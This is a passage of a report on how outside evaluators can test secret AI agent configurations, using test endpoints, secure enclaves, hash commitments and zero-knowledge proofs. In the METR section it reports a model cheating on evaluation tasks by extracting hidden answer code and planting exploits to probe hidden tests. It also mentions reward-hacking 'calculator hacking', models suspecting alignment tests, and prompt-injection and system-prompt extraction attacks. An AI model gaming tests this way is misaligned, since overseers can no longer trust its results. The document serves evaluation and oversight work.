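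Developers now provide some of this access. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models, with and without safety mitigations. METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators of closed models depend heavily on the interface the company chooses to offer.

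### Running a secret configuration

Consider again the online shop with a refund agent. The shop wants an evaluator to test whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, but it won't show anyone the system prompt or the scaffold. It could set up a test endpoint, a private address on its servers that runs a copy of the agent:

1. The shop freezes a copy of the whole configuration and the exact model version, and gives the copy an identifier that appears on every result.
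2. It replaces the payment tool with a simulated one that accepts the same requests and returns the same kinds of reply but moves no money. It also fills the order database with invented customers.
3. The evaluator sends emails by the normal route, so that the scaffold handles them as it would a customer's.
4. The evaluator uses switches to change single parts. A filter can be on or off, a tool can be present or absent, and a short neutral prompt can replace the real one.
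5. The endpoint returns the agent's reply with a log of tool calls, filter decisions and, if the model's developer allows it, the model's reasoning. The log omits the system prompt.
6. On an agreed date the evaluator's login stops working. The shop keeps the frozen copy for a while in case someone disputes a result.

Testing a fixed version matters because products change quickly. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the results came out with the model's system card. In its later report, METR calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests it wasn't the final one. A company that builds on another developer's model can't promise a fixed version unless the developer keeps that version running.

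The simulated tools are probably the hardest part to build well. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions became hard to tell from real ones only when the simulator had the matching code and records of past tool calls. The shop has such records for its own tools, so it is better equipped than the evaluator to build the simulation. The evaluator should still be able to choose some of the simulated tools' outputs, for example to see what the agent does when a payment fails.

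A log of the model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a good result, because it can reveal suspicions that the answers alone don't show. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it didn't appear to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

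### Switching off one part at a time

Suppose the refund agent pays a fraudulent refund in response to 24 of 200 malicious emails. The evaluator sends the same 200 emails again, changing one part of the agent's configuration each time. The agent pays 3 fraudulent refunds with the neutral prompt and 25 with the email filter off.

Something in the system prompt therefore contributes to most of the failures, and the filter does almost nothing against these emails. The evaluator has learned this without reading the prompt or the filter. The shop's staff can read the prompt and look for the cause, which might be a line telling the agent to accept a manager's approval by email.

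The neutral prompt could also reduce failures simply because the agent can no longer issue any refunds, fraudulent or genuine. The evaluator should therefore send some genuine refund requests under every setting and check that the agent still handles them.

Changing one part at a time also gives misleading results when parts work together. If two filters each catch the same attack, switching off either one makes no difference, and both look useless. Each part can also look like the sole cause of a failure that needs both, because removing either one prevents it. The prompt line that made Claude Code worse at coding in April 2026 did so in combination with other prompt changes.

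Testing combinations would solve this, but the number of combinations grows fast. Five on-off switches have 32 possible settings. Testing once with everything on and once with each switch off takes six runs. Also testing with each pair of switches off brings the total to 16, which seems a sensible compromise.

Turning the whole prompt on or off doesn't show which part of it causes a failure. The shop could number the paragraphs and let the evaluator remove them individually. Even so, this can explain only failures the evaluator has triggered, whereas someone reading the prompt might notice a bad rule that didn't apply to any of the test emails.

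Evaluators also need a separate switch for filters when they test what a model can do, because guardrails can hide its abilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a fairly generous interface for its evaluation of that model, published in June 2026. According to METR, OpenAI provided API access to the final version and to a "railfree" one. METR doesn't define the term, but it presumably means a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key risk claims. The list doesn't include ChatGPT's system prompt or tools, which METR didn't need to test the model's abilities.

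METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

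| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The main problem was that the tasks were too easy to cheat on. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and longer access to the same model wouldn't have fixed this.

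Measuring the upper limit of a model's abilities has quickly become harder. In November 2025, METR could still estimate a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. According to OpenAI, an initial estimate of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4 fell to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

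The configuration may also have had some influence. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could test this by changing one at a time, although a lower cheating rate under one prompt wouldn't show how the model behaves under a deployer's prompt.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied. METR also wanted to know whether training might be teaching models to evade OpenAI's monitoring, but said nobody can check this without deep access to internal systems.

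OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a limited number of queries can show

An interface usually limits the number of queries an evaluator can send. Charnock and colleagues point out that the limits on commercial products can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. A test endpoint with a low limit has the same problem.

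The 3/*n* rule shows how much the limit matters. If *n* independent trials all pass, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *n* passes, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1% if none fail and about 1.6% if one fails.

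The bound applies only to the configuration and the kind of inputs that the evaluator tested. It doesn't cover an attacker, who would look for the rare inputs that work.

The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator sends 10 malicious emails 30 times each, and each email either always works or never does, the 300 trials give only as much information as 10, and the bound is about 26%.

Agents use up a query limit quickly. If the shop allows 10,000 model calls a day for ten working days and each refund conversation takes 20 calls, the evaluator gets 5,000 conversations. Split evenly among six settings of the switches, these come to about 830 per setting. If the evaluator finds no failures in a setting, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.36%.

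Evaluators can easily miss rare faults in a test of this size. GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking" occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 real replies. An evaluator with 830 trials would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing it at least once.

Evaluators should therefore negotiate for a number of complete conversations rather than a number of calls, and base that number on the claim they want to check. They should also ask who will pay for the conversations. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. A company that supplies too few tokens can weaken an evaluator's conclusions without formally refusing anything.

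### When the company runs the tests

The evaluator could instead send its tests to the company, which would run them and return the results. The evaluator would then need no login and could not probe the configuration.

The closest public example involves gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with openly available weights. OpenAI tested how dangerous the models could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. It ran the experiments itself because few outside organisations have the equipment, and it showed the methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The reviewers checked OpenAI's tests but did not design or run their own.

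Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined that would give evaluators more control. The audited company provides mock pieces of its system, the evaluator uses them to write and debug the audit code, and the finished code runs remotely on the real system. The shop could supply a dummy agent that takes the same inputs and returns the same kinds of logs as the real one.

Having the company run a test makes most sense when the test needs private data. One example is simulated deployment, which OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.5. An outside evaluator could write the rules for labelling the model's replies without seeing any conversations.

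With a test endpoint, the company has to trust the evaluator not to extract or misuse the configuration, and the evaluator has to trust that the endpoint runs the configuration the company says it does. Company-run tests are much less risky for the company, although it should check that the evaluator's code doesn't copy the system prompt into the results.

The evaluator has to trust the company far more when the company runs the tests than when the evaluator operates the endpoint. The company could run a safer configuration, repeat a test until it passes or leave out failures. Requiring a transcript for every test makes this harder. The evaluator can also repeat a random sample of the tests on the public product, which would probably expose widespread cheating but not a few missing failures. An endpoint that the evaluator operates is clearly better for testing claims that could embarrass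 the company.

### What still leaks

A test endpoint doesn't keep the system prompt secret from a determined evaluator. The usual extraction questions may work on it, and they may work better if the evaluator can switch off a filter that catches leaks. Limiting queries is a poor defence, because a limit that allows 300 useful trials also allows plenty of attempts at extraction. One study extracted prompts from 1,064 public applications by sending each question only ten times.

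Switches can reveal hidden text indirectly. If the agent starts approving $500 refunds when the evaluator removes paragraph 7, that paragraph presumably contains the refund limit. An evaluator can also find a filter's threshold by varying a message slightly until the filter's decision changes. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator of the refund agent doesn't need those probabilities, so the shop should leave them out.

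The shop has to rely on a confidentiality agreement and its logs for the rest. It could scan outputs for passages from the system prompt, but should record matches instead of blocking them, since blocking would change the system under test.

The shop could use its logs of the evaluator's tests to fix only the cases tested. OpenAI has offered some testers zero data retention "where needed", but a company that keeps no record can't investigate suspected misuse or check a disputed result.

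As a reasonable compromise, the shop can log only the time, account and length of each request while the evaluator keeps the full text. The evaluator can also save some tests for the next version of the agent. The shop could still read the emails as they arrive, and preventing that would take something like a secure enclave.

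## Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could let the shop run the evaluator's emails without reading them. An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The evaluator loads its tests, the company loads its system, and each side gets only the results both agreed to release. In 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test a Gemini model this way. A whole product is harder to enclose than a model, mainly because its tools have to reach other computers.

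### How an enclave works

Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and messages in transit. But a computer normally holds data unencrypted in memory while it processes them, and whoever runs the computer can read them there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware in an enclave encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

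According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. To encrypt memory, the chip makes a separate temporary key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

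Encryption alone doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from copying the data out. Users therefore need to know which software is running before they send anything. They find out through attestation, a signed report from the hardware:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
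2. The user sends the enclave a random number and asks for a report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a new public key for the enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the key ties the user's encrypted connection to this enclave and not some other machine.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the expected ones.
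5. If everything matches, the user sends the data. Otherwise, the user sends nothing.

A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows which software it belongs to. Reproducible builds make this possible because the same public source code always produces an identical file, so anyone can rebuild the software and compute the expected fingerprint. Users without the skill to do this can rely on someone they trust, and one honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

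The software must also have no way to leak. An administrator who could log in after the attestation, for example, could change the program. The operating system in an enclave therefore disables remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and the applications have little or no ability to send messages out.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because its lowest layers of software are closed and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the computer's operator would have to collude to defeat the system.

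### Two parties who distrust each other

These measures protect one user from the computer's operator, but an evaluation has two users who also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short open-source program that takes two balances, outputs who has more, then deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then submits their balance.

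The millionaires can both read the whole program. In an evaluation, the company's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may both be secret, in which case each side would have to approve code it can't read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by restricting what the hidden code can do. Even hidden code consists of small, public operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The company shows the evaluator most of its code and redacts the rest. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the redacted parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but knows that it can't leak the test questions.

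The same method protects the company less well. Hidden grading code could leak the company's secrets without a network connection by copying pieces of them into the results, which usually go to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to also exclude operations that leak intellectual property, but these are much harder to identify than operations that use the network.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, a program that manages the whole procedure. One side launches the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the attestation. Each can then give the other a mock version of its secret, such as a dummy model or invented test questions, to use when developing code.

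The two sides then upload their real assets and code, with any redactions, and review each other's submissions. The enclave runs the code only after both approve it, and sends the results to whichever side they chose in advance.

### The pilots

*TRUCE*, a 2024 proposal, suggested running private benchmarks in enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial of this procedure that OpenMined ran later that year with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). No real secrets were at risk, because the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests.

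With everyone on one call, writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the results. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly cheap model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The test ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful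 in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses from its own test. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, so the public learned how the method works but not how safe Gemini is. Confidential tests can still produce public results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the auditor and the company publish benchmark results in a public registry, with cryptographic proof of how the enclave produced them.

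Trask and colleagues are open about three gaps in the Gemini pilot:

- Rewriting the model to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work. Some proprietary code remained that AVERI couldn't inspect and the permitted list didn't cover. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process.
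- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

All three gaps weaken AVERI's protection from Google but don't affect Google's protection from AVERI. Google also owned the machines. If Google had been determined to read the prompts, AVERI would have had to rely partly on Google to find out. The pilot gives better protection against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. Trask and colleagues consider accidental leaks a serious problem in their own right, and a promise not to look can't rule them out.

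### Putting a configuration inside

Neither pilot tested a deployment configuration. The published accounts describe prompts going to a model and answers coming back, with no secret system prompt, tools or scaffold to protect. The pilots also involved only a model's owner and an evaluator, whereas the shop with the refund agent rents its model from a developer, which adds a third party.

The system prompt, the settings and any filters that run as small separate models would be the easiest parts to enclose. The shop could encrypt the system prompt, upload it and let the model read it inside the enclave.

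The rented model is a bigger obstacle, because the shop doesn't have its weights. The developer could join as a third party, upload the weights and approve everyone's code. Otherwise, the agent would have to call the developer's ordinary service from inside the enclave, and the developer could read the evaluator's emails. The developer could prevent this by running its service in an enclave too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. If the service becomes widely available, an evaluator could check the attestations of both enclaves. A shop that uses a model with openly available weights can load them into its own enclave.

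The redaction method doesn't suit scaffold code very well. Code that runs a model is mostly arithmetic on arrays of numbers, so a list of harmless operations can cover it. A scaffold needs to read files, start programs and send requests, and a list that allowed all of these would let it leak information. Reviewing the code instead could take a long time if the scaffold is as large as Claude Code's.

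It may be easier to run the scaffold without restrictions in a compartment with no network connection. The evaluator would then have to inspect the compartment and the way results leave it, but not the scaffold.

A scaffold without a network connection can't call live tools, but a connection could expose the evaluator's test data. When an agent searches the web, its query might include a phrase from the evaluator's test email, which the search company could record. A scaffold built to leak data could hide the entire email in a request. The simplest solution is to put simulated tools inside the enclave, such as the dummy payment system and invented order database from the test endpoint. The evaluator can check the tools' code, but the results may differ from those of the live product, as OpenAI found when it simulated its own deployments.

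For tools that are too hard to simulate, a small gateway program could allow only requests in a fixed format, such as an eight-digit order number, and log each one. A tool that takes free text, like web search, can't be made safe this way. The evaluator could use a saved collection of web pages instead, or accept that some of its tests will leak.

### What the results give away

An enclave does not stop an agent from repeating its system prompt in an answer. AVERI received Gemini's full responses. An evaluator with the same access to the refund agent could try the usual questions for extracting a system prompt, and encryption would not keep a leaked prompt from the evaluator.

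To prevent this, the shop could require that a grading program inside the enclave read the answers and release only a score. The shop can then calculate the most that could leak. Suppose the evaluator runs 300 tests and the enclave releases only the number of failures. There are 301 possible results, so the score carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(301), or about 8.2 bits, roughly one character of plain text. If the enclave releases a pass or fail for each test, the limit is 300 bits, or about 37 characters. Compression could fit somewhat more text into those bits, but the evaluator still couldn't get a long system prompt out in one run. The limits add up over repeated runs, so the shop should also cap the number of runs.

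A score alone is of limited use to an evaluator. If the agent fails 24 of 300 tests, the evaluator will want to read the failures to understand them and to check that the grading program scored them correctly. The enclave could release transcripts of the failures after removing passages that match the system prompt, though a paraphrase of the prompt could still get through. Because the removal happens after the agent has finished, it wouldn't change the system under test, as a filter on the live agent would.

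A secure enclave is rarely worth the effort for protecting a system prompt, since users can often extract the prompt anyway. It is more useful for protecting scaffold code and the evaluator's own tests. The attestation covers only what ran inside the enclave, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a hash of the deployed prompt, that customers get the same configuration.

### An AI auditor inside the enclave

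An evaluator who can't read a configuration could have an AI model read it instead. The evaluator and the deployer would choose an open model that both can inspect and agree on a question, such as whether the system prompt tells the agent to discourage customers from claiming refunds they are owed. The model would read the prompt inside the enclave, and the enclave would release only "yes" or "no", which is one bit of information regardless of the configuration's length.

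Because the model is open, the shop could cheat by running its own copy and rewording the prompt, or adding hidden instructions aimed at the auditor, until the answer is "no". To make this harder, the shop could commit to its configuration before the evaluator picks the exact question, or several different models could vote on the answer. The AI auditor could also make a mistake. If it wrongly answered "yes", the shop could submit an explanation or further evidence for the model to consider inside the enclave, with a record of every appeal so that the shop can't keep trying until it succeeds.

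Unlike a person reading the configuration, an AI auditor limited to set questions can't report an unexpected problem. The evaluator could ask a broader question, such as which instructions a customer might object to, but the answer would reveal more of the prompt. The method seems best for repeated checks. A person could read the configuration once on the company's premises and choose the questions, which the AI auditor could then answer for each new version. The person would still have to return occasionally, because new versions may need new questions.

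### Reading a model's internals without taking them away

An enclave could also protect a model's internals while an evaluator examines them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes doing this through a standard interface that would let evaluators analyse what happens inside the model without seeing its raw weights. Anything they took out would pass through a controlled exit that limits how much they could learn about the model's design. The paper also describes three ways to set up the system, each requiring the parties to trust different organisations.

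For example, an evaluator testing whether a model represents its users' politics could train a classifier on the model's activations inside the enclave and take out only the classifier's accuracy.

The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that has worked on such a design, tried part of it on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave made the model 33.4% slower when the evaluator was reading its internals and 6.7% slower in normal use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting and supplied the platform.

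They also give timings for a second model:

| How the model runs | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| With a standard shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With the shortcut off and internals copied out | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the difference comes from losing the shortcut. Producing one token takes hundreds of small operations. Software normally records the whole sequence and has the graphics chip (GPU) replay it on a single instruction from the main processor. The tool that copies out the activations doesn't work during a replay, so the main processor has to issue every operation separately. Each exchange is slower in an enclave because the link between the two chips is encrypted.

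Reading the model's internals inside an enclave therefore takes almost five times as long as running the model normally without one, but reading them would make the model about 3.5 times slower even without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could keep the shortcut for every layer except the ones the evaluator is examining.

### How much slower ordinary tests run

Trask and colleagues say an enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100 and didn't measure it in the Gemini pilot.

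Later measurements vary. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries on chips of the H100's generation, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. On the newer B200, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss in the low single digits when the software was correctly configured. Phala, which sells enclave-based AI services, found losses on the B300 of 13% to 22% for ordinary models and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. According to Phala, newer chips do everything faster except move data over the encrypted link, so those transfers take up a larger share of the time.

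Even a 25% loss hardly matters for an evaluation, since a ten-hour test would take a little over thirteen hours. It matters far more to a company that serves all its customers from enclaves. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck for evaluations is the human work of legal agreements and code review. This may help explain the gap that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

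Model size could become a bigger problem than speed. The Gemini pilot ran on one chip, but the largest models need many machines. Trask and colleagues plan to connect enclaves across machines next. According to the 2024 pilot report, the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal facts about the model.

### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves that use Intel's and AMD's latest protections. The attacker places a small device between the computer's memory and its motherboard and watches the encrypted traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, though the attacker also needs control of the operating system. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, which attackers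 can also use to defeat NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. A machine with no working protection could then pass the evaluator's checks.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), as it did after two earlier attacks that year on systems with older memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm all gave the same answer to one of those earlier attacks, Battering RAM.

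This answer is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and mainly fears hackers, but less reassuring for an evaluator whose tests run in the data centre of the company it is testing. Trask and colleagues' argument that the operator would need the manufacturer's help doesn't hold for an operator willing to open the machine. TEE.fail works against both AMD's technology, which the 2024 pilot used, and Intel's, which the 2026 pilot used.

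A large company would take a big risk by tampering with its own servers to read a few thousand test prompts, so the danger of tampering is probably small for ordinary safety benchmarks. The danger is greater for a government's tests of cyberattack or weapons knowledge. A data centre that belongs to neither side would help, but developers may refuse to let their most valuable weights leave their own buildings. The shop has less reason to object, especially if its agent already runs on a rented cloud.

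Attackers don't need physical access if the software has flaws. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI and found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have got around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Miller describes breaches at two enclave-based AI services in which the chips' protection held. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave, and the other had a flaw in the software inside its enclave. Volunteers who reviewed the second company's software had noticed part of the problem months earlier but missed the steps the attacker used.

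Adding a scaffold would put much more software inside the enclave, leaving more room for such flaws. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that using enclaves securely is very difficult and requires deep expertise. Many small evaluators lack that expertise, so they may need to hire a specialist to check the enclave before they upload any tests.

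## Checking that the tested configuration is the one in use

An evaluator can test a configuration thoroughly and still learn little about the product if customers get a different one. A company with a secret configuration can change it the day after the test, or prepare a special version for the evaluator, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A mismatch can also arise without any intent to deceive, as it did when Anthropic's staff used different builds of Claude Code from those the public used.

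### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the model it released, so the score didn't apply to the model people could use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the public one.

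Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Even if 27 variants were equally good, random error would make the highest score about two standard errors too high on average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

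A company could do the same with system prompts by trying 27 on an evaluator's test and submitting the best. Even if it gave that exact prompt to every customer, the score would overstate the product's performance. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. An evaluator's report should similarly state how many configurations the company tried and include every result.

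### Committing to a configuration with a hash

A company can commit to one configuration without revealing it by publishing a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that enclaves use to identify software. The shop with the refund agent could do it like this:

1. The shop writes a file containing the model identifier, system prompt, tool definitions, scaffold version, settings and filter versions, in a fixed format.
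2. It adds a random 256-bit number to the file.
3. It computes the file's hash with a standard function such as SHA-256 and publishes the result, 64 characters long, with the date.
4. Later, it shows an auditor the file, including the random number. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the auditor has the file that the shop committed to on that date, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

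The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose a competitor knows everything in the file except the refund limit. Without the random number, the competitor could compute the hash for every whole-dollar limit from $1 to $1,000 in less than a second and see which one matches. With the random number, the competitor would also have to guess which of 2<sup>256</sup> possible numbers the shop used. The shop needs a new random number for each version. Otherwise, an auditor who had seen an old file could test guesses about later ones.

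If the shop joins the parts together before hashing them, it can move a sentence from the end of the system prompt to the start of the tool definitions without changing the hash. Including each part's length in the hashed data prevents this. Better still, the shop can hash each part separately, with its own random number, and then hash the list of hashes. It can then show an auditor the prompt without revealing the scaffold, and the public can see which part changed between versions.

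The model identifier is only a name, so the developer could change the weights behind it without changing the shop's hash. To close this gap, the developer would have to publish a hash of its weights for the shop to include in its own.

A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. They could still be unsafe, since a prompt that tells the agent to cheat customers can produce a match too. The live agent might also be using a different file. The shop could also publish ten hashes and reveal only the file behind the one the auditor would like, so it should have one current hash at a time, in a public log that it can't edit afterwards.

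### Tying each output to an approved prompt

Attestation, the hardware's signed report of what an enclave is running, can connect a commitment to the live product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, while applicants want to know that the agency used the rubric it approved.

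The agency first publishes signed hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software in a public log. An enclave loads all four, and an independent verifier checks the enclave's attestation against the log. For each proposal, the enclave joins the system prompt, the rubric and the applicant's text, runs the model and signs a bundle of evidence with a key that exists only inside the enclave. The bundle contains the output, a timestamp, the attestation, and hashes of the applicant's original file and the model's full input. An auditor can use the bundle to check that the approved configuration produced the output and that nobody altered the output later.

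The refund agent could sign its replies to customers in the same way. An auditor could then collect some real replies and check that each came from the configuration the evaluator tested. But the shop would have to run the agent in enclaves for all its customers, not only during the test.

Bicakci only proposes the grant system and gives no implementation or measurements. Some parts already exist. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that runs a language model in an enclave under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Other parts need research, including how to combine the evidence when several models handle a proposal in turn. Bicakci wants an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest.

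Bicakci suggests that forging an attestation might be possible only for attackers with a government's resources. That seems too optimistic after the cheap TEE.fail attack, especially when the company runs its own servers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could provide similar evidence without special hardware. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then sends with each reply a file proving that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to back up benchmark results.

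The main obstacle has been computational overhead. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that reduces the overhead to below 100 times.

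Anthropic tested FlashProve on the released Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The only previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Before proving anything, the company spends about 39 minutes committing to a model's weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

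Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most products use.

Solberg built a rival system, Sable, which covers the whole reply but doesn't hide the weights:

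| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Checks sampling | No | Yes |
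| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost figures use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Sable suits models with openly available weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

Both systems also generate their proofs for a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI software rounds slightly differently from run to run. In FlashProve's version, the most likely token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept that some legitimate replies would fail the check.

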